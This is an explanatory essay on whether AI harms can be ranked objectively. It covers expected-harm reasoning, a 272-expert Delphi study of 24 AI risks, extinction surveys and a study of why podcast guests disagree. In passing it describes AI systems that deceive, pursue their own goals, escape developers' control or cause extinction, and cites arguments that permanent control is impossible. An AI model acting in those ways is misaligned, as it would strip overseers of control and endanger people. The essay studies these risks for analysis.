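# Can AI risks be ranked objectively? Evidence, values and expert disagreement over which AI harm is worst

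## What does a ranking of AI risks compare, and what could "a matter of opinion" mean?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its harms is the worst. Their answers include human extinction, weapons built with AI's help, power concentrated in a few hands, lost jobs, and the fraud and discrimination that already happen. The disagreement matters because nobody has enough money or attention to work on everything at once. Evidence could in principle settle the factual questions, such as how likely a given disaster is, but it can't by itself settle questions of value, such as how many lost livelihoods are as bad as one death.

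One dispute is whether extinction through loss of control is a greater risk than AI-assisted weapons. Loss of control means harm by AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions and that nobody can stop in time. Weapons are a case of misuse, which is harm by people who deliberately use AI as a tool. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that many AI researchers see the main danger in people, nations or groups who use AI to wipe out their adversaries, while others fear extinction from models that act without human authorisation. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance of that outcome above 10% within ten years. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite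 view when he spoke to the reporters Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Asked to choose between an AI that escapes the lab and kills millions and a virus that does the same, he answered, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus."

Etzioni's virus need not be a weapon or involve AI, but he assumes the same death toll on both sides of his comparison, so his claim is only about probability. Someone else could accept all his probabilities and still rank weapons first because a person chooses to use them. The two may not be arguing about the same thing.

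### Risk, severity and expected harm

Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common uses. The word can mean a harm, such as lung cancer; the cause of a harm, such as smoking; or the probability of a harm, such as the roughly 50% chance that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life. Risk analysts also use it for an average that weights each harm by its probability, and decision theorists speak of "decisions under risk" when they take the probabilities as known.

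Here a risk is a possible harm, described by its probability and its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = Σ pᵢsᵢ

The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives the example of an operation with a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of a different accident that kills one. The expected harm is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths, which means that a hundred such operations would kill seven people on average. Extinction can happen only once, so its expected harm is not an average over many cases and can only serve as a weight in a decision.

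### Three questions inside "which is worst?"

Someone who asks which AI harm is worst may want to know which outcome would be most severe if it happened, regardless of its probability. Or they may want to know which risk is greatest once probability is counted, which is usually measured as expected harm. A funder probably also wants to know where the next unit of effort should go. That depends on tractability as well, meaning how much of the harm the effort would remove.

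The answers can differ. All the figures in this table are invented, and they cover only deaths over the next thirty years.

| Harm | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of these that the next $100 million prevents | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.01% | 800 |
| Pandemic from an AI-assisted weapon | 20% | 100 million | 20 million | 0.01% | 2,000 |
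| Errors by medical AI | 90% | 1 million | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 |

Extinction is the worst outcome by a factor of eighty, the pandemic is the greatest risk, and the money does the most good against medical errors, even though they are the smallest risk. Three people could each be right to name a different harm as "the worst" if one compared outcomes, another compared risks, and the third compared how much good the money would do.

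If the probability of extinction were 1% instead, its expected deaths would rise to 80 million, making it the greatest risk. But $100 million would still do more good in medicine, where it would prevent 9,000 expected deaths, compared with 8,000 for extinction. At 10%, close to the departing researcher's estimate, extinction comes first on every count. In this invented case, it becomes the greatest risk at a probability of 0.25% and the best use of the money at just over 1.1%, so it matters whether the true figure is closer to 0.1% or 10%. The guess about tractability matters just as much, because a tenfold error in it changes the last column by the same amount as a tenfold error in the probability.

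Spending also departs from risk rankings for other reasons. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, write that the bulk of the US Environmental Protection Agency's budget went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public thought it the most serious environmental threat. Experts considered other hazards, such as indoor air pollution, more dangerous to health.

Hansson (2000) gives a reason not to let spending simply follow the last column. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, he attacks the idea, which he calls the technocratic dream, that analysts could calculate the risks in every sector of society by one method and then allocate resources to minimise the total. He argues that traffic safety is closely connected to town planning, and workplace safety to labour law, and that a single calculation ignores how each sector reaches its decisions. This objection seems fair against a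 government that wants a formula to decide for it, but it has less force against a foundation with $100 million to give away, which has to compare its options somehow.

### What goes into a ranking

A table like the one above needs five inputs: the boundaries of each risk, a time horizon, probabilities, severities, and a rule for combining them. Some are much more factual than others.

**Boundaries** between risks depend partly on facts and partly on what the ranking is for. If an AI system slips out of its developers' control and releases a pathogen, the disaster could be classed as loss of control, as a bioweapon attack, or as both. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sketched a bioweapon disaster in which, the Los Angeles Times reported, humans still oversee the attack. Broad and Metz, by contrast, open their list of fears with an AI that launches a bioweapon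 attack itself. Filing such a case under both headings counts the same deaths twice, while filing it under only one makes the other risk look smaller. Evidence can show which disasters share a cause and which share a remedy, but whether to sort by cause or by remedy depends on the ranking's purpose.

The scope of a comparison also limits what we can conclude from a remark. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that biology was by far the area he was most worried about, a line that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted. He was discussing misuse, so he was ranking biology against other things that bad actors might do. His remark doesn't show how he would rank biology against loss of control.

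The time horizon also involves both facts and values, but it depends more on values. When a harm would arrive is a factual question, but people have to choose how far ahead to look and whether a death in 2100 should count as much as one in 2030. For example, a disaster that takes fifty years to unfold would score zero in a ranking that covers only the next ten.

Probabilities are the most factual of the five. People's wishes affect the likelihood of extinction only through what people do about it. But values help determine how much doubt we can ignore, as an example in Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows. A man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. Somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. The man could reasonably say no. The evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now be worse, so he can reasonably ignore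 less doubt. An analyst who drops a remote possibility from a list of AI risks makes the same sort of decision about how much doubt to ignore.

Severity has a factual core, such as how many people a pathogen would kill, but assessing it also requires value judgements. Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, points out that an analyst who measures lost life expectancy gives more weight to the deaths of the young, who have more years to lose. An analyst who counts deaths treats young and old the same, and treats a sudden death the same as one after a long and painful illness. Neither measure is neutral: "To treat the deaths as equal also involves a value judgment." Harms other than death matter too. Hansson (1987) gives the example of pesticides, where some groups wanted above all to remove the products that hurt animals and nature, and others the ones that endangered the workers who handled them.

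People probably miss the value judgement most often in the rule for combining probability and severity, because it looks like mere arithmetic. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both have an expected harm of one death. Hansson argues that they need not be equally serious, and that people who favour precaution have moral reasons to give the large, improbable accident priority. Multiplication also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* describes a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole may gain more than it loses, but the neighbours carry the entire health burden and get a small share of the gains. An analyst who looks only at the totals assumes that this unequal distribution doesn't matter, which is a value judgement.

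One respectable reply is that moral philosophy determines how good or bad each outcome is, and decision theory then adds the probabilities using rules of rationality, with no further moral input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the conventional division of labour. It may be right in principle, but it works only if the severity figures already include everything that anybody is entitled to care about, such as consent and fair distribution. A count of deaths leaves out both and much else.

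### Four senses of "a matter of opinion"

At this point somebody may well say that the ranking of AI risks is just a matter of opinion. That could mean at least four things:

- the ranking rests on values;
- its probabilities are degrees of belief;
- no fact makes it true or false;
- people do not agree on it.

Hansson distinguishes probability as a frequency or tendency in the world from probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is. Airbags fail often enough in collisions for an engineer to collect the cases and calculate a rate. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no rate to calculate, and a probability of "10%" is a measure of someone's confidence.

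It is easy to slide from one of these senses to another, and none of the slides is valid.

It is worse for a disease to kill a million people than to kill one. This claim rests on values and involves no probability, yet hardly anybody disputes it. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a fact makes it true. Moral realists, for instance, hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The fact that a claim rests on values doesn't settle this disagreement without further premises.

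The next example is a fair coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. Everyone present is 50% confident that it shows heads. That confidence is a degree of belief, but they all agree, it doesn't depend on their values, and there is a fact about which side is up.

Suppose two clerks add up the same long column of figures and get different totals, and each is certain of their own. Their disagreement involves neither values nor probabilities, and the column still has exactly one correct total.

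Finally, a novelist never mentions whether her detective is left-handed, and all her readers assume he is right-handed. They agree, they aren't estimating anything, and nobody's values are involved, but no fact makes them correct.

The claim that extinction through loss of control is a greater risk than AI-assisted weapons rests partly on values. Its probabilities are largely degrees of belief, and people disagree about it. Even so, some fact could still make it true. Disagreement among experts doesn't show that there is no answer, just as clerks getting different sums for a column of figures doesn't show that the column has no total. Even if surveys found that every expert gave the same ranking, it could still depend on values they happen to share.

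### Is risk a physical fact or a social construction?

Risk researchers had a version of this argument long before worries about AI, mostly over nuclear power and chemicals. One side holds that risk is a physical fact. Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, defines it as a state of the world that is independent of the people who perceive it, and objects to any definition that confuses what risk is with how people learn about it.

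Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge dangers, is the best-known proponent of the opposing view. He argues that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with dangers and uncertainties, and that risk does not exist "out there", independent of minds and cultures. He grants that the dangers are real but denies that there is any such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk". His main reason is that every stage of an assessment requires judgement, including how to set up the problem, which consequences to include and how to estimate exposure. Even a nuclear engineer's estimate of the risk of an accident comes from a theoretical model full of assumptions.

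He illustrates this with coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, American mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer to count deaths per ton, while a union leader may prefer to count deaths per employee.

Kunreuther and Slovic add an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation. Some were given the odds as chances of survival, others the same odds as chances of death. The share who chose radiation was 18% under one wording and 44% under the other, and the wording swayed physicians as much as everyone else. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that risk is like a game, in that games have no single feature in common and people have to agree on the rules before they play. They therefore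 want the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them, and they expect that applying more science to a conflict over values will tend to inflame it.

The coal figures are both true. A union leader and a minister can agree on every death in every mine and disagree only about which ratio matters for their purposes. The example shows that choosing a measure involves a value judgement, but it doesn't show that the facts are subjective. In the cancer experiment, people's evaluations changed with the wording, but the patients' chances did not, since 68% alive and 32% dead after a year describe the same outcome. Slovic makes a convincing case that assessments of risk depend on values and wording, but his evidence gives much less support to the claim that there is nothing objective to assess.

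Part of the disagreement may be about what "risk" means. A speaker in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) says it is uncontroversial to call risk a social construction if "risk" means the results of a risk assessment, because those results are an analyst's judgements. Rosa uses the word for the state of the world, so both views could be right.

Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both the view that risk is purely physical and the view that it depends only on people's culture or state of mind. He argues that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden, and that each side has tried to remove a complexity that belongs to the concept. His earlier work suggests why the purely physical view fails. He notes that a tourist who hopes for a sunny week speaks of the "risk" of rain, whereas a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of it. The weather is the same for both, but rain is a risk only if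 somebody doesn't want it. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the opposite view fails. A person who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but whatever her culture or state of mind, she runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because the species has no poison.

On Hansson's account, the real task is to identify the factual and evaluative parts of a statement about risk and work out how they combine. This takes longer than declaring risk objective or subjective, but it shows what could change a person's mind. Etzioni and the departing Anthropic researcher disagree about a probability, and evidence about how AI systems behave could bring them closer. A person who accepts all their numbers but still ranks weapons first, because somebody chooses to use them, disagrees about how to combine facts and values, and no test of an AI system would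 resolve that disagreement.

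## Which AI harms do experts rank as worst?

Remarks by a few prominent people show that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view. Finding that out requires asking a large group about the same list of harms, which few researchers have tried. In the most detailed attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The MIT FutureTech research group led the study with the University of Queensland in Australia.

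### How the study worked

It was a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds. Experts rate something and give their reasons, read the others' answers, and can then change their ratings. Because the answers are anonymous, experts have less reason to defer to the most famous person on the panel. Reading the other answers also gives anyone who misread a definition a chance to notice. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

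Experts on the panel for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Universities employed 102 of them, more than any other type of organisation, and only nine worked for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The panel also included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large firms.

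The 24 risks came from a repository that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from discrimination and fraud to weapons, lost jobs and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts imagined five years of "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI. They then divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate it by the most severe kind. The experts then repeated the exercise for "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which companies and governments make cost-effective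 efforts to reduce the risks.

The researchers turned the points into a score between 1 and 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has an example in which a risk gets 20 points for negligible harm, 30 for minor, 30 for substantial, 15 for severe and 5 for catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Saeri and colleagues call the average of these scores "mean severity", but it already includes probability, so it is closer to expected harm than to severity. The researchers also didn't ask which remedies would work, so a funder can't tell from the scores where the next $100 million would do the most good.

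### The top five

These are the five risks with the highest scores. The chance of catastrophe is the panel's average for the five years to 2030, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Risk | Self-declared specialists | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
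| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether people misuse those skills or the system acts on its own. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

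The top five harms are nearly tied on mean severity. First and fifth place differ by 0.05, and an expert would raise her score by that much if she moved five of her 100 points up one level.

The chances of catastrophe are further apart, but their intervals overlap so much that all five include 17.5%. The overlap doesn't prove that the risks are equal, and the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is wide enough that it may well be real. But these figures give little basis for ranking the first four.

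The ranking also depends on the measure used. In the study, misalignment (AI systems pursuing their own goals) had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure had about 14%. Both figures are higher than the one for false information, yet neither risk made the top five. False information evidently did because the ranking also counted serious harm short of catastrophe.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading this as near-certain disaster, because they didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the risks are probably correlated. They also describe the 10% line as a convenient reference level that a risk could cross with small changes to the scale.

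The panel's mean severity rating for every risk was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with mitigation. The smallest reduction is seven times the gap between first and fifth place, so the ratings depend far more on whether the panel expects mitigation than on which of the top five risks it is rating. Even with mitigation, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Mitigation also changed the order. Competitive dynamics dropped from 16.6% to 7%, and only five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last two were not in the original top five. Perhaps the experts think a race between companies is easier to restrain than the growth of data centres. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one short sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they accept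 that experts may have pictured different policies.

The panel also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for acting.

### What the experts worry about most

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick, from the full list, up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Next were power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

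Nearly three-quarters of the panel left the most popular answer out of their top three. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so there is some agreement, but not much. The experts also didn't have to order their three picks, so we can't tell which risk each of them thought was worst.

The two lists differ quite a lot. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but weren't among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more vivid to people who don't specialise in them, or that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the severity list and the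 second a reason to doubt it, but the study doesn't show which is right.

Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation appear on all three of the study's short lists: the top five risks by severity, the top five by concern, and the five that stayed above 10% after mitigation. The study probably can't support a stronger claim about which harms this panel ranks highest. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, is on none of the lists.

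### Why the order is shaky

The average scores being compared for weapons and power centralisation come from different groups of experts, because each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, which tied for the highest chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. But a bioweapons researcher may well have chosen the topic because it frightened them, while a transparency researcher may have come to it as an engineering problem. When two risks are 0.02 points apart, a slight difference in temperament between two groups of raters could reverse their order.

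Some experts also volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues think these volunteers may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. Of the 826 people invited directly by the team or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. These biases probably raise all the scores, but their effect on the ranking is harder to guess.

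The categories overlap, which makes the rankings harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". A system that escapes its developers' control could count as misalignment or as dangerous capabilities, so the absence of misalignment from the short lists doesn't show that the panel dismissed loss of control. Competitive dynamics is hard to rank against the other categories because a race between companies does harm mostly by making other disasters on the list more likely, so the ranking compares a cause with its effects.

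Which harm ranks first also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality are separate entries but could easily have been one. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel chose at least one of them, depending on how many experts picked both, and at the upper end of that range a merged category would overtake weapons. Merging weapons with dangerous capabilities would create a category chosen by between 26.8% and 48.4% of the panel, which could put weapons back in front.

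Experts who vote for "weapons and cyberattacks" may not be thinking of mass death. One who chose it cited phishing, cloned voices and fake messages, which most people would call fraud.

The study's scale did not fit some harms. It had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and caution that its low score does not show that it is unimportant. They add that they probably undercounted harm to animals for the same reason.

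### What other surveys ask

Most other surveys of AI experts don't ask for a comparison of harms. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace's research project has run since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the researchers emailed invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The results weren't published until September 2026. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

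The best-known question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers concern only one risk, so they don't establish how respondents would rank it against others. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may give an AI-assisted dictatorship 40%, and one who gives extinction 2% may still consider it the greatest risk because so many people would die.

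The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, came closer to a comparison. Katja Grace writes in TIME that researchers said how concerned they were about eleven bad scenarios over the next thirty years, such as authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For each scenario, AI Impacts found that at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

But respondents could mark all eleven scenarios as extreme, so the question measured how concerned they were, not how they ranked the scenarios. Counting how many people are worried about each scenario doesn't produce a ranking of which is worst either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of researchers are substantially worried about false information but none think it is the worst danger, while 40% are extremely worried about extinction and all of them think it is the worst. A count of worried researchers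 would still put false information well ahead of extinction.

The 2023 round also gives some idea of how much it matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly adapted version of the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about this danger. They also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of giving their own numbers, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows why surveys that people volunteer for should be read carefully.

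The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, asks experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces its expert panel of computer scientists, economists and other technologists, who answer monthly surveys. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A spring 2026 survey, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

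That spring the institute also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That would be more than 800 million people, over 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% probability of causing a catastrophe. These results don't contradict each other, because the Delphi study counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than the tournaments' threshold. An expert's estimated "chance of catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

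*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could want that because they fear extinction, weapons or mass unemployment, so the result shows that many researchers are worried, but not which harm they think is worst.

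### Who puts what first

No survey gives a headcount for each answer, but the main camps are easy to find, and some of their members have been blunt.

**Extinction** ranks first for a group that includes many current and former employees of the big AI companies. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the danger is "literally everyone on the planet dying", and that he considers this the most likely outcome. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in a post quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and was staying at the company. His colleague Jacob Coxon, who resigned, accused Anthropic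 and OpenAI of racing to build systems that they cannot fully control.

Others in this camp give equally alarming figures. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed a series of interviews, which SMARTmania covered in a Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the interviews, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that they aren't representative.

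The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This differs slightly from Soares's claim, since people could permanently lose control of AI and still survive.

**Misuse for weapons** got the most votes in the Delphi study's question about concerns. One anonymous panellist wrote that cyberattacks by states and others "will be a permanent fixture of AI related risks". Etzioni has a similar view and fears a virus more than an escaped AI.

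**Concentrated power** was the second most common concern on the same panel. Another anonymous expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, has a related worry about AI itself gaining power. He told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it."

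Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, puts **harms already under way** first. He took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that talk of extinction distracts from "mundane but much more urgent issues that are happening right now". Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The Delphi panellist who worried about phishing was likewise concerned with present harms, and also listed biased systems that influence court decisions and organ allocation.

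Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, both told Scripps News that they doubt the extinction scenarios. Their doubts concern how likely extinction is and don't show which AI harm they consider worst.

The same goes for the view of AI as a **normal technology**, popularized by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society gradually and under human control, much as electricity did. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a change of roughly that size. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), its median prediction is that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". That is hard to reconcile with Soares's belief that everyone will probably die, but it is compatible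 with ranking weapons, concentrated power or everyday harms as worst, since earlier technologies on that scale also did great damage.

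## Do experts disagree about facts or about values?

Soares and those who see AI as a normal technology seem to disagree about what will happen, and evidence could narrow that disagreement. But people who differ over values also use forecasts to argue their case, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which kind of disagreement this is. A few researchers have tried to find out.

### Where podcast guests part ways

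Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into five types:

- factual (something is or was the case);
- forecast (something will be the case);
- causal (one thing leads to another or prevents it);
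- definitional (what a term covers);
- evaluative (something is good, bad or desirable).

"Factual" means only that the speaker asserted a fact. Koçak and colleagues didn't check whether it was true.

They then paired every optimistic conclusion about a risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two had never met. For extinction and similar catastrophes, this gave 9,182 pairs. A pair counted as a disagreement only if one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions, and 82% of the pairs met this test. In each disagreement, the researchers looked for conflicting premises. They called a conflict a "root" if it didn't depend on any other, and "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root.

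Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

LeCun expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive gradually. He thinks engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as decades of fine-tuning made turbojets safe. If some systems go rogue, he expects people to be able to use the good ones against them. He argues that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough, and concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

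Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. To control them permanently, somebody would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex program. Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and there would be no second chance after an existential disaster. He concludes that permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

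Koçak and colleagues found seven clashes between these arguments, three of them roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (factual)

They think the answers to the other four questions depend on the forecast: whether step-by-step guardrails are enough, whether engineers can reliably build in obedience, whether better systems are safer, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the right analogy. They add that the dispute is not over values, because both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

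That is probably right about most of the argument, but it oversimplifies a little. Even if Yampolskiy came to agree that progress will be gradual, he could still say that nobody can verify a system that rewrites itself, so that disagreement doesn't obviously depend on the forecast. The two conclusions are also closer than they look, because a risk can be manageable even though nobody can guarantee permanent safety, as with jet engines. To get from "no guarantee" to "too dangerous", Yampolskiy also needs the premise that even a small remaining chance of failure is too much when everyone's life is at stake. This is a value judgement, and it is not among the 23 premises in the two arguments.

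### How often values are at the root

The table shows how the root disagreements about extinction and about jobs were divided by type, on average. The columns for premises show how common each type was in the arguments overall, so a type with a higher figure under "roots" than in the premises column caused more than its share of disagreement.

| Type | Extinction: roots | Extinction: premises | Jobs: roots | Jobs: premises |
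|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

The small remainder consists of definitions. In both debates, the guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and how. They disagreed about values less often than you would expect from the number of value premises.

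Individual disagreements can differ from the average, though. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both accept that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether the job losses will correct themselves without new policies. The other two are about values: whether the transition is desirable given its harm to social stability, and whether urgent action is still needed to help those hurt by a change that benefits people on average.

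Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, a chatbot entrepreneur, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure. Evaluative clashes made up 33.4% of all clashes in this debate, counting roots and derivatives together, while evaluative premises made up 25.6% of all premises. But the debate contained only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4.8 to 20.6 percentage points). The excess of definitional clashes wasn't significant either. Causal clashes were still the most common root, at 42.3%.

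Koçak and colleagues counted clashes without weighting them by importance, so the 11.1% for extinction doesn't measure how much of the disagreement values explain. Two people could disagree about nine technical details that don't affect their conclusions and one value that determines those conclusions, and 10% of their clashes would count as evaluative.

Some of the premises labelled evaluative aren't moral, either. One is the investor Marc Andreessen's "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", which is a standard for evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe something. The share of moral disagreement may therefore be lower than 11.1%.

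However, people often leave their values unstated, and counting only spoken disagreements misses those values. Koçak and colleagues therefore also recorded premises that a speaker left out but the argument needed. They found that 42.5% of the evaluative premises were unstated, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. This method works well for values inside an argument, although the missing premise in Yampolskiy's case suggests that it doesn't catch all of them. It can't do much about values outside the argument, such as whatever led a guest to spend the interview on extinction instead of discrimination.

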